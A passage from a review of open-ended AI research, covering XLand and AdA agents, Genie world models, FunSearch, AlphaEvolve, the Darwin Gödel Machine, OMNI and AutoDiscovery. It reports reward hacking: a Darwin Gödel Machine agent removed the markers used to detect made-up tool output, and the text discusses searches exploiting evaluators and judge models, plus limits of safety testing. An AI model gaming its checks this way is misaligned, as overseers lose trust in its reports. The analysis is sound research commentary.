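where $\phi_{ij}$ is condition $j$ of option $i$. The reward is 1 if every condition in at least one option holds, and 0 otherwise. A task lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, so no agent can score more than 900.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task, the training program had the agent and a player that moved at random each try it ten times. It kept the task only if the random player did badly and the agent usually did better but seldom scored highly. The mix of tasks therefore changed as the agent improved. Without this filter, agents' scores at the 10th percentile of test tasks were about 65 percent lower.

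The final agent earned some reward on 95 percent of the test tasks, none of which had appeared in training, though this required only one successful step out of 900. People could not have solved the other 5 percent either, for instance because a task required an uncooperative opponent to pick something up.

### New tasks and new kinds of task

The test tasks were new, but they came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were not out of distribution. The difference between new and out-of-distribution tasks is easy to miss when the range of tasks is enormous. A later version of XLand has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, and its largest training pool held 25 billion, or at most about one in $4 \times 10^{29}$. Nearly every task the generator produces will therefore be new to the agent, even though all of them follow the generator's rules.

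Stooke and colleagues also built some tasks by hand that the generator could not have produced. In one, the target was on a high platform with no ramp, whereas every platform in training was accessible. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the platform, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. It succeeded outside the training distribution by combining familiar actions in a new way. But Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may just move objects around when it has no better plan, in which case it made the ramp partly by luck. The agent failed on tasks that required several ramps.

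The agent also failed when a chasm separated it from the target. It fell in and stayed there. None of the training landscapes had a place that an agent could not escape.

More training fixed some of these problems. On a selection of the handmade tasks, the agent at first scored at least 39 percent of the best possible result. After about 30 minutes of extra training on each task, it scored 77 percent, while agents that started from scratch scored 9 percent with the same amount of training. The broad training made new tasks easier to learn. However, the extra training added each task to the training distribution, so the 39 percent score better measures what the agent could do outside it.

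### Learning the rules during the test

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out the rules of each game as it played. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. One such rule replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. AdA attempts each task several times. Its parameters stay fixed, but it remembers what happened in earlier attempts.

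In one handmade task, AdA must hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One pair of objects produces the cube, while another pair disappears and makes the task impossible. AdA typically tries different pairs in its first attempts, then repeats the successful one more efficiently. It therefore gets information that was not in its training data, although it learned to look for such information in training.

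AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 percent of 1,000 test tasks from the generator. On 30 handmade tasks, it improved about as quickly as 19 human players. The players complained of lag, so their rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than their scores.

AdA had limits that matched its training. In the "Spacer tool" task, the player must bring two objects together, but touching either one destroys it. People worked out that they could push them with a third object. AdA did not, and Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. An agent trained with up to six attempts per task also stopped improving after 13 attempts. An agent with a longer memory, trained with up to 24 attempts, kept improving for more than half an hour.

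Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised test scores, especially for larger networks. Adding more tasks like "Spacer tool" might well fix that failure too, but someone would first have to notice what was missing, so the new idea would come from the designer rather than the agent.

### From a game engine to a world model

Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's new abilities also began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the size of its network and the limited variety of XLand. Google DeepMind's Genie models could remove the limit on variety by generating worlds. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a source of "unlimited diverse training environments for future general agents".

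Genie is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change as someone moves through it. There is "no game engine running in the background", according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. Genie 3 generates video one frame at a time, using up to a minute of earlier video, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Genie 3's successor in October 2026. The new model adds sound and more realistic physics, and users can change the weather or introduce characters by typing.

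Genie can produce a far wider range of scenes than XLand but cannot yet fully replace it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of about a minute of continuous interaction, half the length of an original XLand task. Objects can change or drift over time, and scenes with several independent agents remain difficult. Google DeepMind lists agent training among the system's potential uses.

Scoring is another problem. XLand's program knows the position of every object, so it can check exactly whether an agent has reached its goal. Genie produces pictures and sound, so another model may have to judge success from them, and an agent could learn to exploit the mistakes of either model. If Genie simulates ice incorrectly, an agent that practises on it will learn the same errors. Generated worlds may be good places to practise skills, but they are therefore a poor source of new facts about the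 physical world. Researchers would need to test agents in a separate simulator or a real setting to measure how far the skills carry over.

### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues see this kind of work as a route to superhuman AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People keep making discoveries and inventing things, so a superhuman AI must be able to do this too.
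3. To keep discovering things, a system must continually adapt to what it has already produced.
4. A fixed data set is unlikely to teach this, because people seldom keep a full record of how their ideas developed.
5. The fastest route is therefore to combine models with algorithms that form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results.

The second step is plausible but doesn't follow from the first. An AI could be better than everyone at surgery, programming and law without being able to invent new things forever. The formal definition of open-endedness also requires that an observer can learn from what the system produces, but a superhuman AI might write correct proofs that no person could follow. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system would no longer be open-ended for people who couldn't understand it. So an AI may need to be open-ended for human observers if people are to learn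 from it and oversee it, but not to be superhuman.

The fourth step is a claim about efficiency. Hughes and colleagues grant that someone could in principle collect in advance all the data that any future superhuman AI will learn from, but they think this would be a very slow way to build one. Some records of the process exist, such as the saved code changes that OpenAI's diff model learned from, but they rarely include the reasoning or the abandoned attempts.

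Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that improvement from scaling up training on passive data alone "will soon plateau". The rapid improvement in AI since then doesn't refute this prediction, because developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning. It doesn't confirm the rest of their argument either. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of mathematics problems goes beyond passive data, but it isn't open-ended, because the problems eventually run out. Developers might make a lot of progress with many such finite sets of problems.

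### Lila, Recursive Superintelligence and Sakana

Stanley began building an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences in 2025. By September 2026 it had nine people, including Lehman and David D'Ambrosio, who came from Google DeepMind. Lila Sciences tests its models' proposals in automated laboratories. The projects include a search for new mRNA medicines and work on quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. Joel Simon, a team member, is designing software that could track a language model's earlier suggestions and prompt it for different ones, which might reduce the repetition that other researchers have measured.

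Laboratory experiments can reveal facts that no programmer knew, which the XLand and Sodarace simulations cannot. But experiments are slow and expensive, so a laboratory could not test nearly as many molecules as a simulator can test robots. Lila's algorithms will therefore have to choose candidates much more carefully.

Lila's account of the team describes plans and work in progress but no discoveries. The team planned to release a collection of papers and a white paper in the autumn of 2026. The white paper would cover generating ideas, judging which are interesting, studying how models represent them, and automating the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Team members differ on how much more is needed. Thomas Sheppard thinks "true transformative creativity" probably needs another breakthrough, while Lehman points out that evolution, a "simple brainless algorithm", produced human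 beings.

Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who worked on both AdA and the 2024 argument at Google DeepMind, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. Clune calls it the closest comparison to Lila's team, but it applies open-endedness to AI that improves itself instead of to the physical sciences. Testing is much faster as a result, because a computer can run a modified program immediately. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) describes an existing self-improving system, the Darwin–Gödel Machine, which alters itself and tests the results, and which has done well on programming benchmarks. But a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a system is better at improving itself, so the gains could level off.

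Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has a laboratory for self-improving AI and a separate Frontier Intelligence Group that looks for alternatives to current methods. Sakana AI (2026) announced the group in September and lists "Greatness Cannot Be Planned" among its principles, after Stanley and Lehman's book. The group's members have already published research, including a way to train networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. This could lead to new kinds of AI, but it doesn't test whether a system can go beyond its training data. Sakana also lists the recent experiment that replaced Picbreeder's users with models, which is more relevant to that question.

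### Testing a system that is meant to surprise

Safety tests usually assume that a system will go on behaving as it did during testing. Suppose testers examine 1,000 designs from a system and find none that are dangerous. If later designs come from the same distribution, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 3 in 1,000 are dangerous, because

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

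An open-ended system breaks this assumption by definition, because its later products must become harder to predict from what observers have seen. Testers would have to keep testing, and earlier results would become steadily less informative.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the tension between controlling an open-ended system and letting it be creative. Strict limits can prevent harmful results but may also rule out useful stepping stones.

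Hughes and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness often require the same things. People need to understand what a system produces, and the system needs to alert them to important surprises. Without guidance, it might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. But learnability in their formal sense is not enough for safety, because a chemist could get steadily better at predicting the structure of a system's molecules without noticing that one is toxic.

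The danger is greater if a system acts on its ideas immediately. At Lila, D'Ambrosio expects people will still be needed for "sanity-checking" automated research. These checks would be most useful before an experiment begins, but checking every proposal would slow the research down.

Because some failures will be impossible to foresee, Hughes and colleagues want safety measures that adapt and become stronger after each one. This could work well for failures that people can detect and reverse. Researchers could reset the simulation after the XLand agent fell into a chasm, but a real accident may not allow a second attempt.

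Google DeepMind's precautions with Genie 4 address a narrower risk. The company tested whether Genie would generate harmful content, which is a different question from what an agent might learn by practising in its worlds. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers could use it at launch. Google DeepMind later opened it to some subscribers and developers.

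In a 2025 talk, Edward Hughes compared self-improving AI to children, who may surpass their parents but grow up within a culture that teaches them its norms. He suggested that AI embedded in human institutions could be safer than AI developed in isolation. Air Street Press, summarising the talk, adds that this would require visibility, control and the right incentives, none of which is guaranteed. The comparison is also imperfect because children take almost two decades to grow up, which gives parents and schools time to notice problems. Institutions would have far less time to respond to a system that could improve itself within days.

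## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and evolutionary search with language models

At OpenAI, Stanley's team used a language model to edit programs that describe robots. Google DeepMind later applied the same idea to open problems in mathematics. A computer can often check an answer to these problems in seconds, even though nobody knows how to find a better one. DeepMind's two main systems for this are FunSearch, from 2023, and AlphaEvolve, from 2025.

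### How the loop works

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe how FunSearch works:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which scores any candidate program, and a simple program to start from.
2. FunSearch picks two programs from its store, favouring high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
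3. A language model continues the prompt by writing a new version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. If it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, FunSearch discards it.
5. Otherwise the program goes into the store with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

Step 3 is close to language model crossover, a method Elliot Meyerson, Lehman and others proposed in 2023, in which a model takes several "parent" texts and writes a "child" that tends to combine their features. To keep the store varied, FunSearch divides it into islands that evolve separately. Periodically, it clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each one from a good program on a surviving island.

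The language model's parameters never change during a run. What it is likely to write does change, because later prompts contain better programs.

Suppose turning the starting program into a record-breaking one takes five changes, in a fixed order, and each proposal has a 1 percent chance of containing any given change. About one proposal in 10 billion would contain all five. If the search stores each program that gets one change further, it needs about 100 proposals per change, or about 500 in total.

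This works only if each change raises the score. If the third and fourth changes help only as a pair, finding that pair takes about 10,000 proposals. If the score doesn't rise until all five changes are in place, the store is useless and the odds are again one in 10 billion. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when every answer fails.

### Cap sets

In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards without a set has 20. The cap set problem is to find the largest such collection for any number of features, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 without a set, while the largest previously known had 496.

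The researchers wrote a fixed outline, or skeleton, that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every card a zero. The published results took about a million samples from Codey, a Google model trained on code. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

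The model could not have copied the collection from its training data, because nobody had published one that large. But the construction has some striking similarities to a known one with six features, so it is closer to what Boden calls exploratory creativity than to transformational creativity.

People contributed more to a related result on the cap set capacity, which is roughly the factor by which the largest collection grows with each added feature. Mathematicians had proved that it lies between 2.2180 and 2.756, and FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Because FunSearch had produced a short program instead of a long list of points, the researchers could read it and notice that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

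A program can also work on cases that the evaluator never scored. FunSearch used fairly small problems to evolve a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible. On test problems of that size, the rule used 5.30 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81 percent for a standard rule called best fit. Its advantage grew on the largest problems in the same collection, where the figures were 2.47 and 4.94 percent.

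### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

FunSearch changes one function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change whole files with hundreds of lines. It uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It stores programs using a combination of islands and a method inspired by MAP-Elites.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of smaller matrices and using his method twice takes $7 \times 7 = 49$. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving compounds for large matrices, because a computer can divide them into blocks again and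 again. For matrices with $n$ rows, the work grows as

$$n^{\log_4 49} \approx n^{2.807} \quad\text{or}\quad n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792}$$

AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 mutations, it made the program much better. The changes included adding random noise and a penalty that pushes numbers towards whole and half values. The real discovery is the multiplication method, since the improved program is largely a new combination of known techniques, most of which would be familiar to people who train neural networks.

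Readers soon pointed to older methods with as few or fewer multiplications. *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) had already mentioned one by Shmuel Winograd that uses 48, and *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* cites one from 1970 that uses 46. These methods assume that $ab = ba$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they fail when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote and claim a record only for methods that work on blocks.

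A more serious reason to doubt that AlphaEvolve was first is that Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in 2024, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably didn't copy Kaporin's method. Dumas and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, who found that no change of coordinates turns one method into the other. Dumas and colleagues also rewrote AlphaEvolve's method without complex numbers, which is impossible for Kaporin's method, according to the 2026 paper. Epoch AI still lists 48 multiplications as the best known figure for both complex and rational numbers.

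### Results on many problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for a mathematical object with the best possible score. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them, beat it on about 20 percent, and fell short on the rest. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It also lowered a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

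In November 2025, the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, with two colleagues, published a larger study of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. One of the improved constructions was for the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the problem's setters already knew the answer.

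The matches are harder to interpret than the improvements. An existing record may already be the best possible, or the model's training data may have described the construction.

### What the model, the store and the evaluator contribute

The FunSearch researchers ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does, on a task related to cap sets. The goal was a full collection of 3,003 vectors. The complete system succeeded in 2 of 5 runs. It succeeded once with one program in each prompt instead of two, and never with a single island, without the skeleton, or with only the starting program in every prompt. Five runs are too few to compare success rates, but the complete system's collections were also larger on average.

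The researchers also tried replacing the language model with random changes. After more than 50 million programs, the best collection was at least 240 vectors short of the full one, even though the test was fairly generous because they had tuned the random changes with good solutions in mind. StarCoder, a weaker language model, never found the full collection either, but it still beat the previous record for the cap set capacity. The language model therefore contributed a great deal, though it did not have to be the best one available.

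Novikov and colleagues report similar results for AlphaEvolve. It did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small model, and worse on both matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem when every prompt contained the same starting program.

More recent tests cast doubt on the need for an elaborate store. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI designed to need few samples. ShinkaEvolve's developers had used it to pack 26 circles into a square in 150 generations, for about $12. The first method samples many programs from a model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, and each prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

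Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
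| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Both also beat it on 8 of 10 programming problems in a separate test with 50 programs each. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so luck may have affected some results. But two of the researchers had ties to Sakana AI, and a ShinkaEvolve developer helped with the runs, so the comparison probably didn't treat ShinkaEvolve unfairly. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), outperformed ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems, but this is weak evidence that its more complex design helps if simple sampling can do about as well.

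Better models may explain why plain sampling failed for FunSearch but did well here. In the example with five changes, if the chance of each change rises from 1 to 50 percent, a single proposal contains all five about 3 percent of the time, so a store adds little. The sphere results suggest that harder problems still need more than this, since every $20 method fell far short of even the old record of 592. Those results can't show whether AlphaEvolve's advantage came from its store, its budget or its instructions.

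Instructions can greatly affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle-packing problem includes hints, among them the name of a suitable optimisation tool and a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle. The system found its best packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

None of these tests removed the evaluator. Sampling in rounds ignores scores when choosing what goes into the next prompt, so a search can sometimes proceed without the evaluator's guidance, but it still needs the evaluator at the end to find the best program among hundreds.

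### Agents that rewrite their own code

The evolving program can also be an AI agent. Jenny Zhang, Clune and others introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from the archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work join the archive even if they score lower than their parents, since they may lead to better agents later.

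The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Agents improved less when the researchers removed the archive or had a fixed agent make all the edits. The language model never changed, so the gains came from using it better. Its abilities limited what the agents could do.

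Some gains of this kind may be partly luck, because an agent's score varies from one test to the next. If 50 equally good agents are tested and each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be almost 7 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used three search methods, including ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling, to design agents for AIME problems. The chosen agents scored more than 10 points lower on a new set of problems, while a majority vote among several answers dropped only about 5 points and did better overall. The new problems were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. When the researchers retested the most promising agents more thoroughly before choosing one, repeated sampling found an agent about as good as a vote among ten answers.

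### Who poses the problem

In all these searches, people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided what form a solution could take. One could therefore object that the systems only explore spaces that people have already defined, and that defining those spaces is the creative part.

Gideoni and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, every method they compared lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions and was easier to optimise. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large. The researchers call existing systems a "confined" form of open-ended search because the systems don't change the parts of the set-up that matter most.

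*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

One reply is that a solution can be original even when someone else posed the problem. Mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted from a better cap set and could check any candidate, but they had not found the one with 512 points. Human researchers also spend much of their time on problems that other people posed, and people don't usually think this makes their solutions less original. The reply seems right about solutions, but it doesn't show that the systems can produce new concepts or problems.

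The requirements have also loosened. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues said FunSearch worked best with a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a skeleton with one part to evolve. They thought proving theorems was out of reach because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof. Gideoni and colleagues report that by 2026 George Tsoukalas and others were using AlphaEvolve to look for proofs of open theorems, and that a very simple alternative was competitive with it.

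A search also tests an evaluator far more heavily than a person would. If a program that checks circle packings allows tiny overlaps to account for rounding errors, a search could make every pair of neighbouring circles overlap by the permitted amount and report a new record. In their work on matrices, Novikov and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding every number to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the result, so that an approximate answer could not pass.

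Agents are harder to check exactly. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop agents from making up the output of tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up output.

A system could take over some of the work of posing problems if it could change the formulation but not the final check. For the uncertainty inequality, it could propose new families of functions to search, and a separate program could confirm that any function the system found proved a bound on the original quantity. If the system reached 0.3482 without a hint, the researchers would have contributed only the original question and the check.

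## Systems that choose what to explore without a fixed score

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a person to write an evaluator for each problem. Nobody can write an evaluator that decides which experiment to run next or whether a story is worth developing. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) lists what people normally supply before an AI system starts work: the problem, a way of representing it, a goal, the tools and the evaluator. More searching cannot make up for a bad choice among these. For example, a search will not find a property that its evaluator ignores. A system that explores by itself has to make some of these choices, so it has to judge which new things are interesting.

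### Interest as a target

Researchers have tried to write formulas for how interesting something is, but search algorithms tend to exploit them. An algorithm that rewards unpredictability can get stuck on random noise. One that rewards novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface, as happened in Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls. Rewarding an agent for improving at a task avoids the noise, because practice doesn't make noise more predictable. But the agent could keep improving forever at trivial tasks, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different ways.

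Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, see these as cases of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They instead ask a language model what is interesting, since it was trained on a large amount of text about what people find interesting and boring.

OMNI first estimates which tasks an agent is ready to learn. It keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one slower to change than the other, and favours tasks where the two differ most. It then prompts a language model with what the agent can already do, and the model labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI makes the boring tasks a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

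The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 of the game's own tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. In a second test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks and the code that checked whether the agent had done them. The table shows how many tasks the typical agent learned.

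| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting | Crafter, interesting and boring | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 | 13 |

Agents that concentrated on interesting tasks also learned more of the boring ones, probably because an agent that can make a pickaxe can easily collect more wood. In Crafter, the language model did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' own labels for which tasks were boring. However, the boring tasks were repetitions, combinations or rewordings of others, so the result shows that a model can recognise redundancy, not that it can spot a promising direction people would overlook.

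The kitchen result is harder to interpret because much of GPT-4's advantage may come from choosing easier tasks. It suggested simpler ones, like picking up a knife, while the two other methods used random tasks of up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread.

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method. OMNI puts little optimization pressure on its judge, because no part of the system is trained to get the judge's approval. If developers trained a task generator to do so, it would probably find tasks that only sounded interesting. The researchers suggest correcting the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary. OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check, in which a model compares each new task with only the most similar ones in the archive, because the whole archive would not fit in a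 prompt.

### A model as judge of quality and kind

MAP-Elites needs a score and a set of features, which are easy to supply for walking robots but not for stories. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to supply both. One model writes a new text based on texts already in the grid. Another answers a question such as whether this is a good story about a spy and a politician, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the quality score. Its answer to a similar question, such as whether the ending is happy or tragic, determines the text's cell in the grid.

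GPT-4 wrote and judged all the poems. The grid covered five genres and five tones, and each of its 25 cells could earn up to 10 points. After 200 poems, the method's total averaged 130 points, compared with 76 for asking for 200 poems without further guidance. But the evolutionary search may not have been necessary, because asking for a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time worked about as well as the best version of the method.

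These totals come from the same kind of judge that guided the search, so human ratings are a better test. For opinions and short stories, human raters' combined scores for quality and variety averaged 0.772 for the new method and 0.767 for repeatedly using one fixed prompt with examples. They rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on quality alone, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. The raters were members of the team and their colleagues, but they didn't know which method had produced each text.

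The method also showed early signs of Goodhart's law. The model's scores mostly agreed with people's, but the agreement weakened among texts that the model rated between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that the model rated highly but readers did not. They suggest using several different models as judges, which would help only if the models made different errors.

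People still had to choose the features. When the grid sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected the other character. The grid did not reward interaction between the two, which a writer would care about.

### Rewarding surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) replaces interest with surprise, which is easier to define. The system receives a data set but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result changes its judgment of whether the hypothesis is true.

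To measure this, the system asks a language model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose the model answers "true" $k$ times before and $k'$ times after. If $\theta$ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis, the two beliefs about $\theta$ are

$$P(\theta) = \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{results}) = \text{Beta}(1+k+k',\; 1+2n-k-k')$$

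A Beta distribution spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1, more narrowly as the number of answers grows. The Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two:

$$\text{BS} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{results}) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose the model says "true" in 2 of 10 answers before the experiment, which gives an average belief of 0.25. If the results support the hypothesis and all 10 later answers are "true", the average rises to 0.59 and the surprise is 4.6 bits. If the results contradict it and no later answer is "true", the average falls to 0.14 and the surprise is 0.8 bits. The system counts only the first outcome as a discovery, because the average belief crossed 0.5.

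Each hypothesis can lead to further ones, which form a tree. To decide where to continue, the system gives each branch a value of

$$\frac{S}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $S$ is the number of surprises in the branch, $N$ is how often the search has visited it, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the branch it grew from, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours those that the search has neglected.

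With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 data sets, this search produced 5 to 29 percent more surprises than the alternatives. In a separate study, people with postgraduate degrees in science or engineering found 67 percent of its discoveries surprising. The figure was 15 percent when the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that a language model called interesting, and 11 percent when they asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising. Comparing beliefs before and after therefore worked much better than asking the model directly.

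But people didn't find the surprising discoveries more interesting. Average human ratings for interest were between 0.73 and 0.76 whichever reward the system used, and ratings for usefulness were just as close. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that surprise and interest are different things and the system increases only surprise.

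A reward for surprise could also favour mistakes, since a bug in the code can produce a surprising result. The researchers checked 175 experiments on one data set and judged that about 98 percent of the programs followed the plan. But they didn't report the rate among the surprising results alone, where bugs would be most common. Specialists may also already know a result that is surprising given the model's predictions.

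### Whether the judge restores the old bias

All of these systems depend on a model that learned from human writing. Lehman and Stanley objected to fixed goals because the steps towards a discovery seldom resemble it. A model that judges ideas by what people used to find interesting could reject those steps too. For example, a model trained on chemistry texts from the early 1860s, just before Kekulé proposed the benzene ring, might have rejected a ring as a mistake.

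This kind of error is hard to measure because researchers seldom develop the ideas that a judge rejects, but there are signs of it. The models that replaced Picbreeder's users kept returning to the same subjects. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) compared how six leading models and people rated the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 5. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s and almost never identified the ideas that people had rated 1 or 5. A search guided by these ratings would have trouble telling a highly original idea from a fairly original one.

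AutoDiscovery is less exposed to the problem because the data determine how each experiment turns out. Conventional beliefs in the model may even help, since they make results that contradict the textbooks count as surprising. However, a reward for surprise cannot help with hypotheses that the model never proposes.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu, Clune and others introduced in 2024, automates a whole research project. It generates ideas, uses a language model to judge which are worth pursuing, writes code, runs experiments and produces a paper. A second version in 2025 added a tree search over experiments, and its developers described the results as workshop-level, referring to the workshops where researchers usually present early or smaller work. According to Agarwal and colleagues, people helped filter its hypotheses, so it didn't choose its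 direction entirely on its own.

Experts can misjudge an idea when they see it only on paper. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, in which experts rated a language model's proposals as more novel than people's. The model's ideas lacked variety, however, and it was poor at evaluating its own work. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the AI advantage shrank. A proposal can seem original partly because nobody has yet tried it and found the practical problem that makes it fail. The first study is therefore good evidence that models can write proposals that experts consider new, but weaker evidence that those proposals lead to better research.

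### Model judges against experts

Language models can be worse judges than people. In June 2026, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, took 746 recent computer science papers and worked out which research questions each had addressed. They gave models the earlier work that had most influenced those papers and asked for five new questions. Two models and two human experts then compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the original one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged which question was less obvious:

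| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the original question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |

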